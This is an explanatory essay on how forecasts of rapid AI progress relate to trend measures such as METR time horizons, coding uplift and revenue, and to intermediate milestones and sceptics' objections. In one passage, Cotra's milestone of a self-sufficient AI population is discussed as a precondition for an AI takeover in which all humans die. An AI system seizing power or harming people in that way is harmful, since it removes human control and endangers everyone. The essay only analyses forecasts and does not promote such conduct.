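# Linking forecasts of rapid AI progress to present trends and intermediate milestones

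## The parts of an AI forecast: endpoint, trend and milestone

An AI forecast, or "timeline", is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters make these estimates by surveying researchers, running prediction markets, extending trends in computing power or test results, and writing scenarios. That level is often "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Published dates run from 2027 to the end of the century, and some heads of leading AI companies give the early ones. Checking a forecast before its date arrives requires finding out which measured progress, if any, it depends on and what would have to happen first.

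In March 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Much of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which the AI safety group Redwood Research published in late 2025, supplies the many details missing from that forecast.

Anthropic gave an *endpoint*, the final capability or event being forecast, and a date for it, but didn't specify a probability. "We expect" suggests better than even odds, but other statements from the company sound weaker, and Redwood used about 50% as a working interpretation. Anthropic named no *trend measure*, a quantity that forecasters track over time and extrapolate, such as a test score or a company's revenue. If it had, it would also have needed a *linking premise*, a reason to think that a particular value of that quantity amounts to powerful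 AI or comes shortly before it. Anthropic also gave almost no *milestones*, which are observable developments that should appear before the endpoint, each with a date or range. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted what share of code AI would write by certain months. Redwood knew of no other predictions from the company about what the start of 2026 should look like if powerful AI was a year away.

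### Endpoints

Amodei describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to use a computer in all the ways a remote employee can, and able to finish tasks on its own that take days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Nobody can test "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" directly, so Redwood restated the description as work the system could do. It could do AI research with virtually no human help, nearly all the remote scientific work of any given company in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of this at the start of July 2027, Redwood would count the forecast as false.

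The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, uses a much narrower endpoint, the *Automated Coder* (AC). An AC exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company need not actually lay anyone off. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives separate dates for the AC and for superintelligence, which means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

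Surveys of AI researchers use broader endpoints. In the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) meant that unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi quotes the fuller wording from a later round, which includes instructions to think of "feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. He notes that this is a high bar because "every task" includes physical work. Other respondents in the same surveys were asked about *full automation of labour*. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the series, defines this as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

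The newest survey round dates from December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Researchers put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2042 and on full automation by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report that also gives the HLMI dates from earlier rounds. For full automation, the 2017 paper's estimate is 122 years from the time of the survey, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), gives the dates from the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

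| Year of survey | HLMI, 50% chance by | Full automation of labour, 50% chance by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | about 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

This gap is odd because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Machines that beat people at every task also beat them at every occupation, so by the survey's definitions full automation should come no later than HLMI. The 2017 paper calls the two questions "logically similar". AI Impacts puts them to different people, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves, but both groups come from the same pool and their answers are half a century apart. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a delay, but the definition concerns only what people could build. (Language models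 drafted most of the RAND report, and researchers checked it.) Portfolio notes that the survey team finds it unclear why the gap is so large. Perhaps "every occupation" brings surgeons and plumbers to mind in a way that "every task" does not, though this is a guess.

The survey dates also depend on how the answers are collected and combined. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a continuous probability curve to each person's three points, combine the curves, and find the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%. That year alone doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. In the 2023 survey, HLMI had a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Some respondents name the year for a given probability and others name the probability for a given year,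 and Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects can move a date by 10 to 15 years with the definition unchanged. In the latest round, about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and those who work at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

Narrower endpoints get much earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the project has since shortened its timelines again. These forecasters are not the survey respondents, so the difference in endpoint explains only part of the gap between 2028 and 2098. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey Anthropic ran on its own staff and on US adults,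 allows a cleaner comparison. It found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic staff, the figures were 91% and just over half.

Forecasters have to agree on an endpoint before anyone can tell whether they actually disagree or are just using words differently. They would still not all agree on a date. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, reach very different conclusions.

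### Trend measures

Many recent forecasts lean on the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, starts with people. It has skilled humans do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take, so that each task has a length in human time. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve of the chance of success against the logarithm of task length. On a logarithmic scale, going from 5 minutes to 10 is the same size of step as going from 5 hours to 10. The curve can be written as

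P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve stands at 0.8.

In late 2025 Redwood extended METR's trend to the end of 2026 and got time horizons of about 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80%. Those two points fix β at roughly 0.83, which determines the rest of the curve. Success would reach 90% on tasks of about 68 minutes and 99% on tasks of under 4 minutes, though the last figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and is only an illustration. A "16-hour" system could therefore be one that nobody would trust unsupervised with an hour's work if mistakes were serious. These task lengths are the time a human would need, and the AI may take far less time,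 or more.

According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the best systems of 2023 could do AI research tasks lasting seconds, and those of 2026 can do tasks that take experts hours to days. METR's benchmark tasks, however, are easier to check than most real work. Redwood guesses that a model's time horizon on engineering tasks inside an AI company is about half its METR figure. Anyone who argues from the benchmark to the workplace needs a conversion like this as part of the linking premise.

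The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale to track progress over a long period. A single benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and it stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often reach that point within two years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, builds the index with a statistical model that gives every AI model one capability number and every benchmark a difficulty. The further a model's capability lies above a benchmark's difficulty, the higher its expected score. Epoch fits all these numbers at once, so two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models whose tests overlap with both. The resulting unit has no everyday meaning, so a ten-point difference does not correspond to any particular amount of work.

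*Effective compute* is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms so that equal values mean equal capability. If a developer uses ten times as much computation as before, and new methods get three times as much out of each unit, effective compute grows thirtyfold. Forecasters like this measure because they can project spending on chips some way ahead. To forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, they also need an estimate of how much effective compute it requires. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the forecasters used time-horizon anchors to set this requirement in the AI Futures Project's original model.

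That update also covers two other measures, uplift and revenue. *Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, with 1x meaning no speedup. An engineer who does 40 hours' worth of work in 32 has an uplift of 1.25x. Uplift is easy to overstate because people remember the tasks where AI helped most. In Anthropic's survey, 59% of staff said that tasks well suited to AI take a quarter of the time or less, a speedup of at least 4x. But if those tasks would fill half of someone's week without AI, and AI speeds them up 4x but doesn't help with the rest, the week's work takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of a week, an uplift of 1.6x.

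A *revenue run rate* is recent revenue scaled up to a year, so a company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion. Revenue is harder to inflate than a test score because customers pay for what they find useful. But it also depends on prices, marketing and how quickly firms change their habits, so a given revenue is only indirect evidence of how close Automated Coder or powerful AI is.

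### Milestones

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and the public to estimate the longest 80% time horizon that METR would record by the end of 2026. This is a good milestone because it specifies a measure, a date and an organisation that will publish the answer. The median estimates were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon recorded when the survey opened in April was 1.5 hours.

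The conclusions a milestone supports depend on how it relates to the endpoint. Some milestones are *necessary*, meaning the endpoint cannot happen without them, though it may still be a long way off once they have happened. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra complains that "AGI" has become too vague to forecast and proposes a "self-sufficient AI population" instead. This means AI systems that, with the chips, power plants and robots they depend on, could keep making copies of themselves if every human died. AIs that killed everyone before reaching that point would not survive either, so self-sufficiency is necessary for an AI takeover in which all humans die and the AIs carry on. Cotra says it is not necessary for takeover in general, because AIs might hold power while still relying on people for physical work.

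A *sufficient* milestone guarantees the endpoint. By the argument about tasks and occupations, HLMI is sufficient for full automation of labour, regardless of what the survey respondents thought. Strictly sufficient milestones like this tend to be of little use as warnings, because the endpoint has arrived by the time anyone observes them. Full automation of AI research looks more useful, but it is sufficient only when combined with the linking premise that automated researchers would quickly produce AI that is good at everything else. Forecasters sometimes treat it as sufficient on its own.

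Most milestones that people watch, such as the share of code that AI writes, are only evidence for a forecast. At Anthropic, that share rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes the company's figure for November 2026 as more than 90% of merged code. One would expect this rise on the way to powerful AI, but also if AI had only become very good at writing code under close human direction. Redwood made this point with earlier numbers. Anthropic employees said in 2025 that Claude was speeding them up by 20 to 40%, at a time when AI probably already wrote most of the company's committed code. A high share makes the forecast more probable, but how much more depends on what else could have produced it.

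Waiting for the endpoint would be simpler, but Redwood objects that the answer then comes too late for anyone who has to act on it. A historian can wait until July 2027 to settle whether Anthropic was right, but governments and companies need to change their plans sooner if powerful AI is coming in early 2027. If it is not, they would like to stop planning around it. With HLMI the wait could be sixteen years. Sarma and colleagues add that the field has few resolved forecasts to judge its methods by. They recommend that planners write down in advance which observations would make them reconsider. Two of their suggestions are an AI system that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.

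## How to tell whether a forecast depends on current advances

People often cite recent AI progress in support of a date they would have given anyway. To test whether a forecast depends on a trend, we can ask how far, if at all, the forecaster would move the date if the trend measure stayed at today's level while existing systems remained in use and researchers kept working. The forecast depends heavily on the trend if the date would move from 2030 to 2045, and not at all if it would stay at 2030, even if the forecaster cites the trend as evidence.

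Most forecasts depend partly on current advances, because most forecasters see several routes to the endpoint. For example, a forecaster might give a 50% chance of AGI by 2032, with 40 points coming from present methods continuing to improve and 10 from a discovery nobody has made yet. If present methods stopped improving, the chance of AGI by 2032 would fall to roughly 10%, and the year in which the chance reaches 50% could be decades later. The 40-point drop is a steadier measure of dependence than the change in date, which also varies with how the forecaster spreads the remaining probability over later years.

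A forecast can be consistent with current trends without depending on them. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in March 2026 that timelines of one to four years "are consistent with existing trends". Timelines of fifteen years may also be consistent with those trends.

### Four kinds of forecast

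In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains that his team made its forecast by extending the trend in METR's time horizons and estimating which horizon would be enough to automate coding. If time horizons stop growing, that calculation gives no date.

The scenario's date is older than the calculation, though. When the writing began in early 2024, METR had not yet released its time horizons, and 2027 was already Daniel Kokotajlo's median. He thought AI was good at almost everything except long tasks with many steps, where it has to notice and correct its own mistakes, and that a few more tenfold increases in training aimed at such tasks might be enough. Lifland told AXRP that the numerical timelines forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning, and that moving the scenario to another year would have meant a lot of rewriting. The new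 work did move his own median, from the mid-2030s to about 2031. So Kokotajlo's date depended on growth in training, and Lifland's depended partly on time horizons as well. Anyone applying the test has to specify which trend stops and ask how the forecaster would revise the date, because the published justification may have come later.

Forecasts that rely on AI R&D feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, can slip by more than the length of a pause in progress. Suppose time horizons stayed flat for a year while companies kept adding chips and researchers. The forecaster would have to push the forecast back by that year and also conclude that each new ability takes more computation and research than expected. In AXRP's interview, Lifland treats the time until AI automates coding and the time from there to superintelligence as correlated, since both depend on how much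 capability a given amount of input produces.

Other forecasters think present methods will fall short but that a breakthrough will produce a successful new one by a certain date. Their forecasts should hardly change if the present trend stopped, though there could be indirect effects. Revenue from today's models pays for chips and researchers that a new method would also need, so a stall that frightened investors could delay the breakthrough. A stall could also bring the breakthrough forward if researchers abandoned present methods sooner. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

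A forecast from a base rate can ignore recent progress completely. Suppose someone knows only that researchers have pursued human-level AI since 1956 and that 70 years have gone by without success. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that success comes in the next year after n failures, which here is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance of success within m years is

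m / (n + m + 1)

and this reaches one half when m = n + 1. The median is therefore 71 years away, in 2097, and it stays there if every trend in computing stops tomorrow.

Forecasts based on general expert judgement are harder to classify. The surveyed researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence moved more than a decade earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. ChatGPT came out between the two, so many of them were probably reacting to current advances. Only the respondents could say how far their dates depend on the trend continuing, and finding out would require a survey question about it.

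### The trend argument and what can go wrong with it

An argument from a trend to a date needs four premises:

1. The measure has grown at a known rate.
2. Whatever drives the growth will continue until the forecast date.
3. A certain value of the measure amounts to the endpoint or shortly precedes it (the linking premise).
4. No other necessary ability is missing.

If premise 1 fails, there is no rate of progress to extrapolate, and the date could be wrong in either direction. Time horizons now have this problem for the best models, which have reached the limit of METR's tasks. Wiblin reports that by July 2026 one could say little more than that these models often complete tasks of 12 to 24 hours. If premise 2 fails because the drivers of progress run out, the endpoint comes later, and the delay depends on how much growth was still to come.

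If the linking premise is false, the measure can reach its target on schedule without the endpoint following. The forecaster converted test results to work incorrectly, and AI needs more or less growth than the forecaster thought. If premise 4 is false, no amount of growth in the measure is enough. The date then depends on when someone supplies the missing ability, and there may be no trend from which to predict that.

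Most well-known sceptics of early dates reject one of the last three premises.

### Slowing inputs

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave reasons to doubt premise 2 in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He pointed out that each halving of a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computation. Error falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is computation, so ten times as much computation cuts the error by only 11%. Wiblin says that the world's available AI computing triples each year. A millionfold increase would take more than 12 years at that pace, which probably won't last. The AI industry has kept it up partly by diverting chips and memory from phones and gaming, and by 2030 it will be using a huge fraction of total production. The number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only 20% a year.

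Lifland expects AGI much sooner than most sceptics do, but he also expects a slowdown. He told AXRP that investment, chip production and hiring can't keep growing at their present rates, and that growth in these inputs will slow "quite a lot in a few years" if AGI has not arrived. He and the sceptics therefore disagree mostly about whether AGI will arrive before the slowdown.

The best reply to Ord is that error falls slowly even while models become able to do much more. Wiblin reads the Epoch Capabilities Index as having risen two to three times faster since September 2024, when developers introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Other readings of the data show a smaller change. Better algorithms also raise effective compute without new chips.

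Wiblin argued in January 2026 that more than half of 2025's gains might have come from using more computation on each question, which would eventually make AI cost more than people. He partly withdrew this argument after Redwood Research found that AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed at about 3% of the human cost as the tasks grew. These points support a forecast for 2028 more than one for 2036, because the limit on chips remains.

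### Benchmarks and real work

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, according to Ord's Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*. He doubts that benchmark results translate into automated jobs nearly as fast as short timelines require. According to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he emphasises that models with advanced knowledge still fail at simple tasks that depend on context.

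*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a related objection to the linking premise: benchmarks reward the parts of a job that are easy to test. Passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's work, because that work doesn't consist of answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to take decades to reorganise around AI, as factories did with electricity. That is a reason to expect late adoption, but it leaves open when the capability arrives.

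Wiblin describes two tests on which the same model got very different results. GDPval, which OpenAI built, consists of well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions. In September 2025 the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time, though by then the graders were AI models. AA-Briefcase tests a month of work involving thousands of disorganised files. Fable 5 had the best result, but it completed everything in a task only about 3% of the time. An employer who knew only the GDPval figure would have badly overestimated how much work the model could take over.

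The main reply to these objections is that performance on messy work is improving too. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, final balances rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year. The designers think a good human player would make over $60,000. Wiblin also describes a real café in Stockholm managed by an AI. The café spent $16,000 of its $18,000 in two months, but the AI did hire two baristas and find an electricity supplier. In the Epoch podcast, Erdil's colleague Matthew Barnett points to the rapid progress that scale has already brought in areas such as games, language and mathematics. He thinks more computation and new training methods may close the remaining gaps relatively quickly.

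Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. METR's human testers see the software for the first time, and Wiblin thinks that someone who knows it well might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time. If that held for every task, all time horizons would be ten times too long. At one doubling every four months, even a constant tenfold gap would delay the endpoint by only 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. A gap that widens as models improve could delay it by decades. No measure covers both clean and messy tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap is constant or widening.

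### Missing abilities

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects premise 4. He argues that models trained mainly to predict text lack an adequate model of the physical world and can't plan well. He thinks human-level AI needs a different design. If he is right, the time horizon could double many more times without AI reaching human level.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took a milder position in October 2025. He called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. He found that they lacked, among other things, continual learning, the ability to retain what one learns on the job. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that programmers had been handed a "powerful alien tool" and that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Wiblin describes this as a complete reversal, but the remarks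 he quotes are about programming and contain no new date for AGI.

The events of those two months are the best reply to both men. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on continual learning or on models of the world. Developers had continued to increase scale and use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and the chance of an error at each step fell. Small improvements of this kind have large effects on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time. A model that appears to lack an ability may therefore have it but use it unreliably.

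The reply is weaker for endpoints broader than coding. It shows that a useful coding agent doesn't need continual learning, but an AI that replaces an employee with a year's knowledge of the company still might. If training on tasks that a computer can check, such as code, also improves work that it can't check, continued growth should eventually close the gap in messy work. If it doesn't, developers could end up with AIs that are superhuman at programming but still can't run a café. Wiblin knows of no published estimate of how much training on checkable tasks improves other work.

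### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the classic argument about missing abilities in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree made progress towards flying to the moon. The climber does get closer, and a graph of his height would rise, but no tree is tall enough to reach the moon. Dreyfus later called this mistake the *first-step fallacy*, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. According to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), he meant the belief that every improvement since the first programs, however trivial, is a step along a continuum that ends in AI.

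Dreyfus thought the record of his own time showed the fallacy. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in 1960 a chess program he had helped write lost to a ten-year-old novice. After an early success with mechanical dictionaries, five US government agencies spent about $16 million on automatic translation and gained mostly a better understanding of how hard language is. Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had quickly solved many problems, but these were the simplest, and the few that remained were very hard. On that account, a count of solved problems would have made the work look nearly finished when the hardest part remained.

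Dreyfus also saw that slow progress could have two causes. Researchers might be on a continuum where each advance is harder than the last, just as a body gets harder to accelerate near the speed of light. Or they might face a gap that their method can't cross, like the man in the tree. Premise 2 of the trend argument fails in the first case, and premise 4 fails in the second. Dreyfus believed there was a gap and listed the activities beyond it. He wrote that digital computers could make only slight headway with some of these and that the rest were "totally intractable".

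| Ability | Dreyfus's judgement in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | slight headway | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | slight headway | DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016 |
| Proofs that need intuition | slight headway | an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry in 2026 |
| Translating natural language in context | intractable | millions of people use automatic translation every day |
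| Recognising varied and distorted patterns | intractable | neural networks recognise faces and handwriting |

Dreyfus wrongly concluded that "the boundary is near". Digital computers did everything in the table, including the things he had thought would need a different kind of machine. A few years after Dreyfus wrote, Seymour Papert of MIT was already mocking his confidence. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) singled out the claim that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since played it at amateur level.

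However, Dreyfus was right that extending the trend in 1965's programs, which were built on hand-written rules, would not lead to success in language and pattern recognition, and this matters more for forecasting. That success came from neural networks that learn from examples. Chess fits neither man's prediction well. Deep Blue won largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves, the approach Dreyfus expected to remain crude, but it won thirty years after the date Simon predicted.

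A list of abilities that computers have acquired can't show that they will acquire the rest, since anything still missing isn't on it. It does suggest that sceptics do better when they say a particular method won't work by a particular date than when they say a machine can't do something. Sceptics also need more than past disappointments to support their case. A letter in The New York Review of Books made this point against the mathematician James Lighthill, who had recommended that Britain stop funding AI research because earlier predictions had failed. The letter's argument was that unless he could explain the failures better, researchers might soon overcome whatever had caused them. Karpathy's objection is useful by this standard because he named a specific obstacle, continual learning, that others can look for progress on.

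### Why near dates depend more on the present

A forecast for next year leaves little time to build anything that is missing. Data centres take a year or more to construct, so most of the computers for an AGI in 2027 must already exist or be on order. New methods also take time to develop. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Current systems should also already show the necessary abilities, even if they perform them badly or unreliably. Kokotajlo's original case for 2027, for example, held that one major ability was still weak and that there was a known way to train it.

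A forecast for 2046 can be sound without most of the evidence from current advances. Someone in 2006 who correctly predicted the AI of 2026 could have cited the growth of computing power, but not large language models, and hardly any of the benchmarks that forecasters now extrapolate. If a necessary method doesn't exist yet, that would almost rule out a forecast for one year from now, but it would be only weak evidence against a forecast for twenty years from now.

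Some parts of a forecast can depend on current advances much more than others. *Broad Timelines* divides one of Kokotajlo's forecasts by US presidential term. He gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. If the current trend stopped today, most of the 28% would disappear. The 24% would probably grow, since it already covers the cases in which present methods don't produce transformative AI soon.

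A forecast depends on current advances if what AI does in the next year could change it. Wiblin's forecast clearly does. He moved his dates about a year earlier because of evidence from 2026, and he says he would make another large change if AI-run shops began to make a profit in competition with humans. Lifland's forecast partly depends on current advances. He told AXRP that his belief in an eventual acceleration of time horizons is "not really sensitive to the past data", because it rests on an argument that AI will one day outdo people at tasks of any length. The base-rate forecast of 2097 doesn't depend on current advances. Another year without AGI would move it to 2099, however much AI improved that year.

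## Extending a measured trend to the endpoint

Once a forecast turns out to depend on a trend, anyone can redo the calculation behind it. The forecaster chooses a measure, fits its rate of growth, decides which value amounts to the endpoint, works out when the trend will get there, and repeats the calculation with other plausible inputs. If the measure doubles at a steady pace, the date follows from one line:

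months to threshold = doubling time × log2(threshold / present value)

The logarithm counts doublings. Going from 1 to 8 takes three of them, so at 4 months per doubling it takes a year.

This example uses a present time horizon of 12 hours, the low end of the range for the best models in July 2026. Some forecasters would set the threshold at a month of an engineer's work (about 167 hours), and others at a year's work (about 2,000 hours).

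| Threshold | Doublings from 12 hours | At 4 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 3.8 | 15 months | 27 months |
| One work-year | 7.4 | 30 months | 52 months |

Counting from July 2026, the dates run from October 2027 to late 2030.

The doubling time matters most because it multiplies everything else. A factor-of-two error in the threshold or the present value moves the date by only one doubling, but such errors are common and add up. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The ends of that interval are 2.1 doublings apart, or more than eight months at the faster pace. Mixing success rates causes errors of similar size. Redwood's projected horizons for the end of 2026 are 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80%, a gap of 2.4 doublings. Someone who sets a threshold for 80% success but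 starts from the 50% horizon will get a date about ten months too early.

### How fast time horizons double

METR first published its trend in March 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated it with 228 tasks instead of 170, including more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
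| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the top row match partly because METR reused the old scores for models from before 2023. In the lower rows, the new tasks give faster growth. Although the models themselves had not changed, the new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

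The choice of period matters more. Progress sped up around 2024, when companies began to scale up reinforcement learning, and forecasters disagree about whether the faster pace will last. In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected growth to fall back towards the long-run average once reinforcement learning made up most of training computation, because companies could no longer increase its share. *METR Time Horizons* forecast the slowdown for 2026 or 2027, but it hadn't clearly arrived by spring 2026. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results, fits doubling times of 129 days since 2023 and 188 days overall, using models up to April 2026.

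The work-year threshold is 22 months away if the doubling time is 89 days, and 48 months away if it is 196 days. The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. By that rule, a trend that began in 2024 can support a forecast for 2028 or early 2029, but hardly one for 2035. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on present doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months, somewhat longer than in METR's fit since 2024.

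### From time horizons to coding uplift

Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median requirement was 80% success on tasks that take a person one year. Lifland's requirement, in the model that the AI Futures Project had released in December, was about 125 years. The two are about seven doublings apart, which is 28 months if each doubling takes four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and look at the same data, so such a large disagreement is a reason to doubt that the threshold is a useful concept. By August the AI Futures Project had come to doubt whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

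Its August 2026 update therefore introduces a model based on coding uplift. Since 1x means no help, the forecasters assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. The formula becomes

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log2((uplift at Automated Coder − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x when the Automated Coder arrives, and a doubling time of 5 months for the excess over 1x. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

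| Input changed | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|
| None (Kokotajlo's medians) | 4.2 | 21 |
| Present uplift 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 |
| Present uplift 1.5x | 5.2 | 26 |
| Present uplift 4x | 2.7 | 13 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |
| Doubling time 8 months | 4.2 | 34 |
| Automated Coder at 32x | 5.0 | 25 |
| Automated Coder at 100x | 6.6 | 33 |

The table's range of present uplift is plausible. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, from a METR experiment, as something like a lower bound, and Anthropic staff reported an average of 4x in an April 2026 survey. His alternative doubling time of 3.5 months also comes from staff surveys, corrected for one unusually strong model. Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x, the median in the project's full model, adds less than four months to the forecast.

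Surveys may still be good enough to estimate the growth rate. If staff always overstate the excess by a factor of two, their answers double at the same rate as the true excess. Only the present value is wrong, and correcting it means the trend needs one more doubling to reach the endpoint. But if staff began to overstate the excess more as AI coding became fashionable, the estimated doubling time is also wrong, and that error affects every later step.

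A reader of the update asked how a speedup could ever turn into a willingness to lose all the programmers. Making people twenty times faster is no use if there are no people. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) contains a formula that makes the difficulty precise. Its author, Thomas Kwa, assumes that once AI can do a task, the task takes almost no time, and that people must do the rest. If AI can do a fraction f of the work, the speedup is

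1 / (1 − f)

Under this formula, an uplift of 20x means that AI does 95% of the work and people do the other 5%. At 100x, people do 1%. In Kwa's model the automated fraction approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a company could have an arbitrarily large uplift without an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project avoids this by letting its automation curve rise towards 105%, so that at some point AI can do everything, because its forecasters think it unrealistic that some important coding tasks would always need a person. They're probably right, but the 20x figure depends on that judgement as well as on any measurement of speed.

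### Revenue, and the agreement between the methods

The August update also adds a method based on revenue. The annualised revenue of the leading AI company has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess what revenue a company would have just after building an Automated Coder.

At the index's current growth of about 15 points a year, the past relationship implies tenfold revenue growth every year. The forecasters expect slower growth and use a current rate of five to seven times a year. If an Automated Coder corresponded to a hundredfold rise in revenue, it would be 24 months away at the tenfold rate and 28 to 34 months away at the forecasters' rates. Because the method ties revenue to capability and not directly to time, anything that slows AI progress also slows projected revenue growth. But the method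 ignores profit margins and how much computation a company sets aside for customers, which also affect revenue.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project tried a cruder version that needs no such guess, extending the trend in AI revenue until revenue was as large as the world economy. Revenue of $20 billion a year, growing 4.1 times annually, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The project gave this extrapolation some weight but noted that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

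The forecasters now give uplift the most weight of the three methods. They have a clearer idea of the uplift an Automated Coder implies than of the revenue or time horizon it implies, and they expect excess uplift to stay closer to an exponential than time horizons will. The drawback is that nobody can measure uplift well, whereas time horizons are easier to measure.

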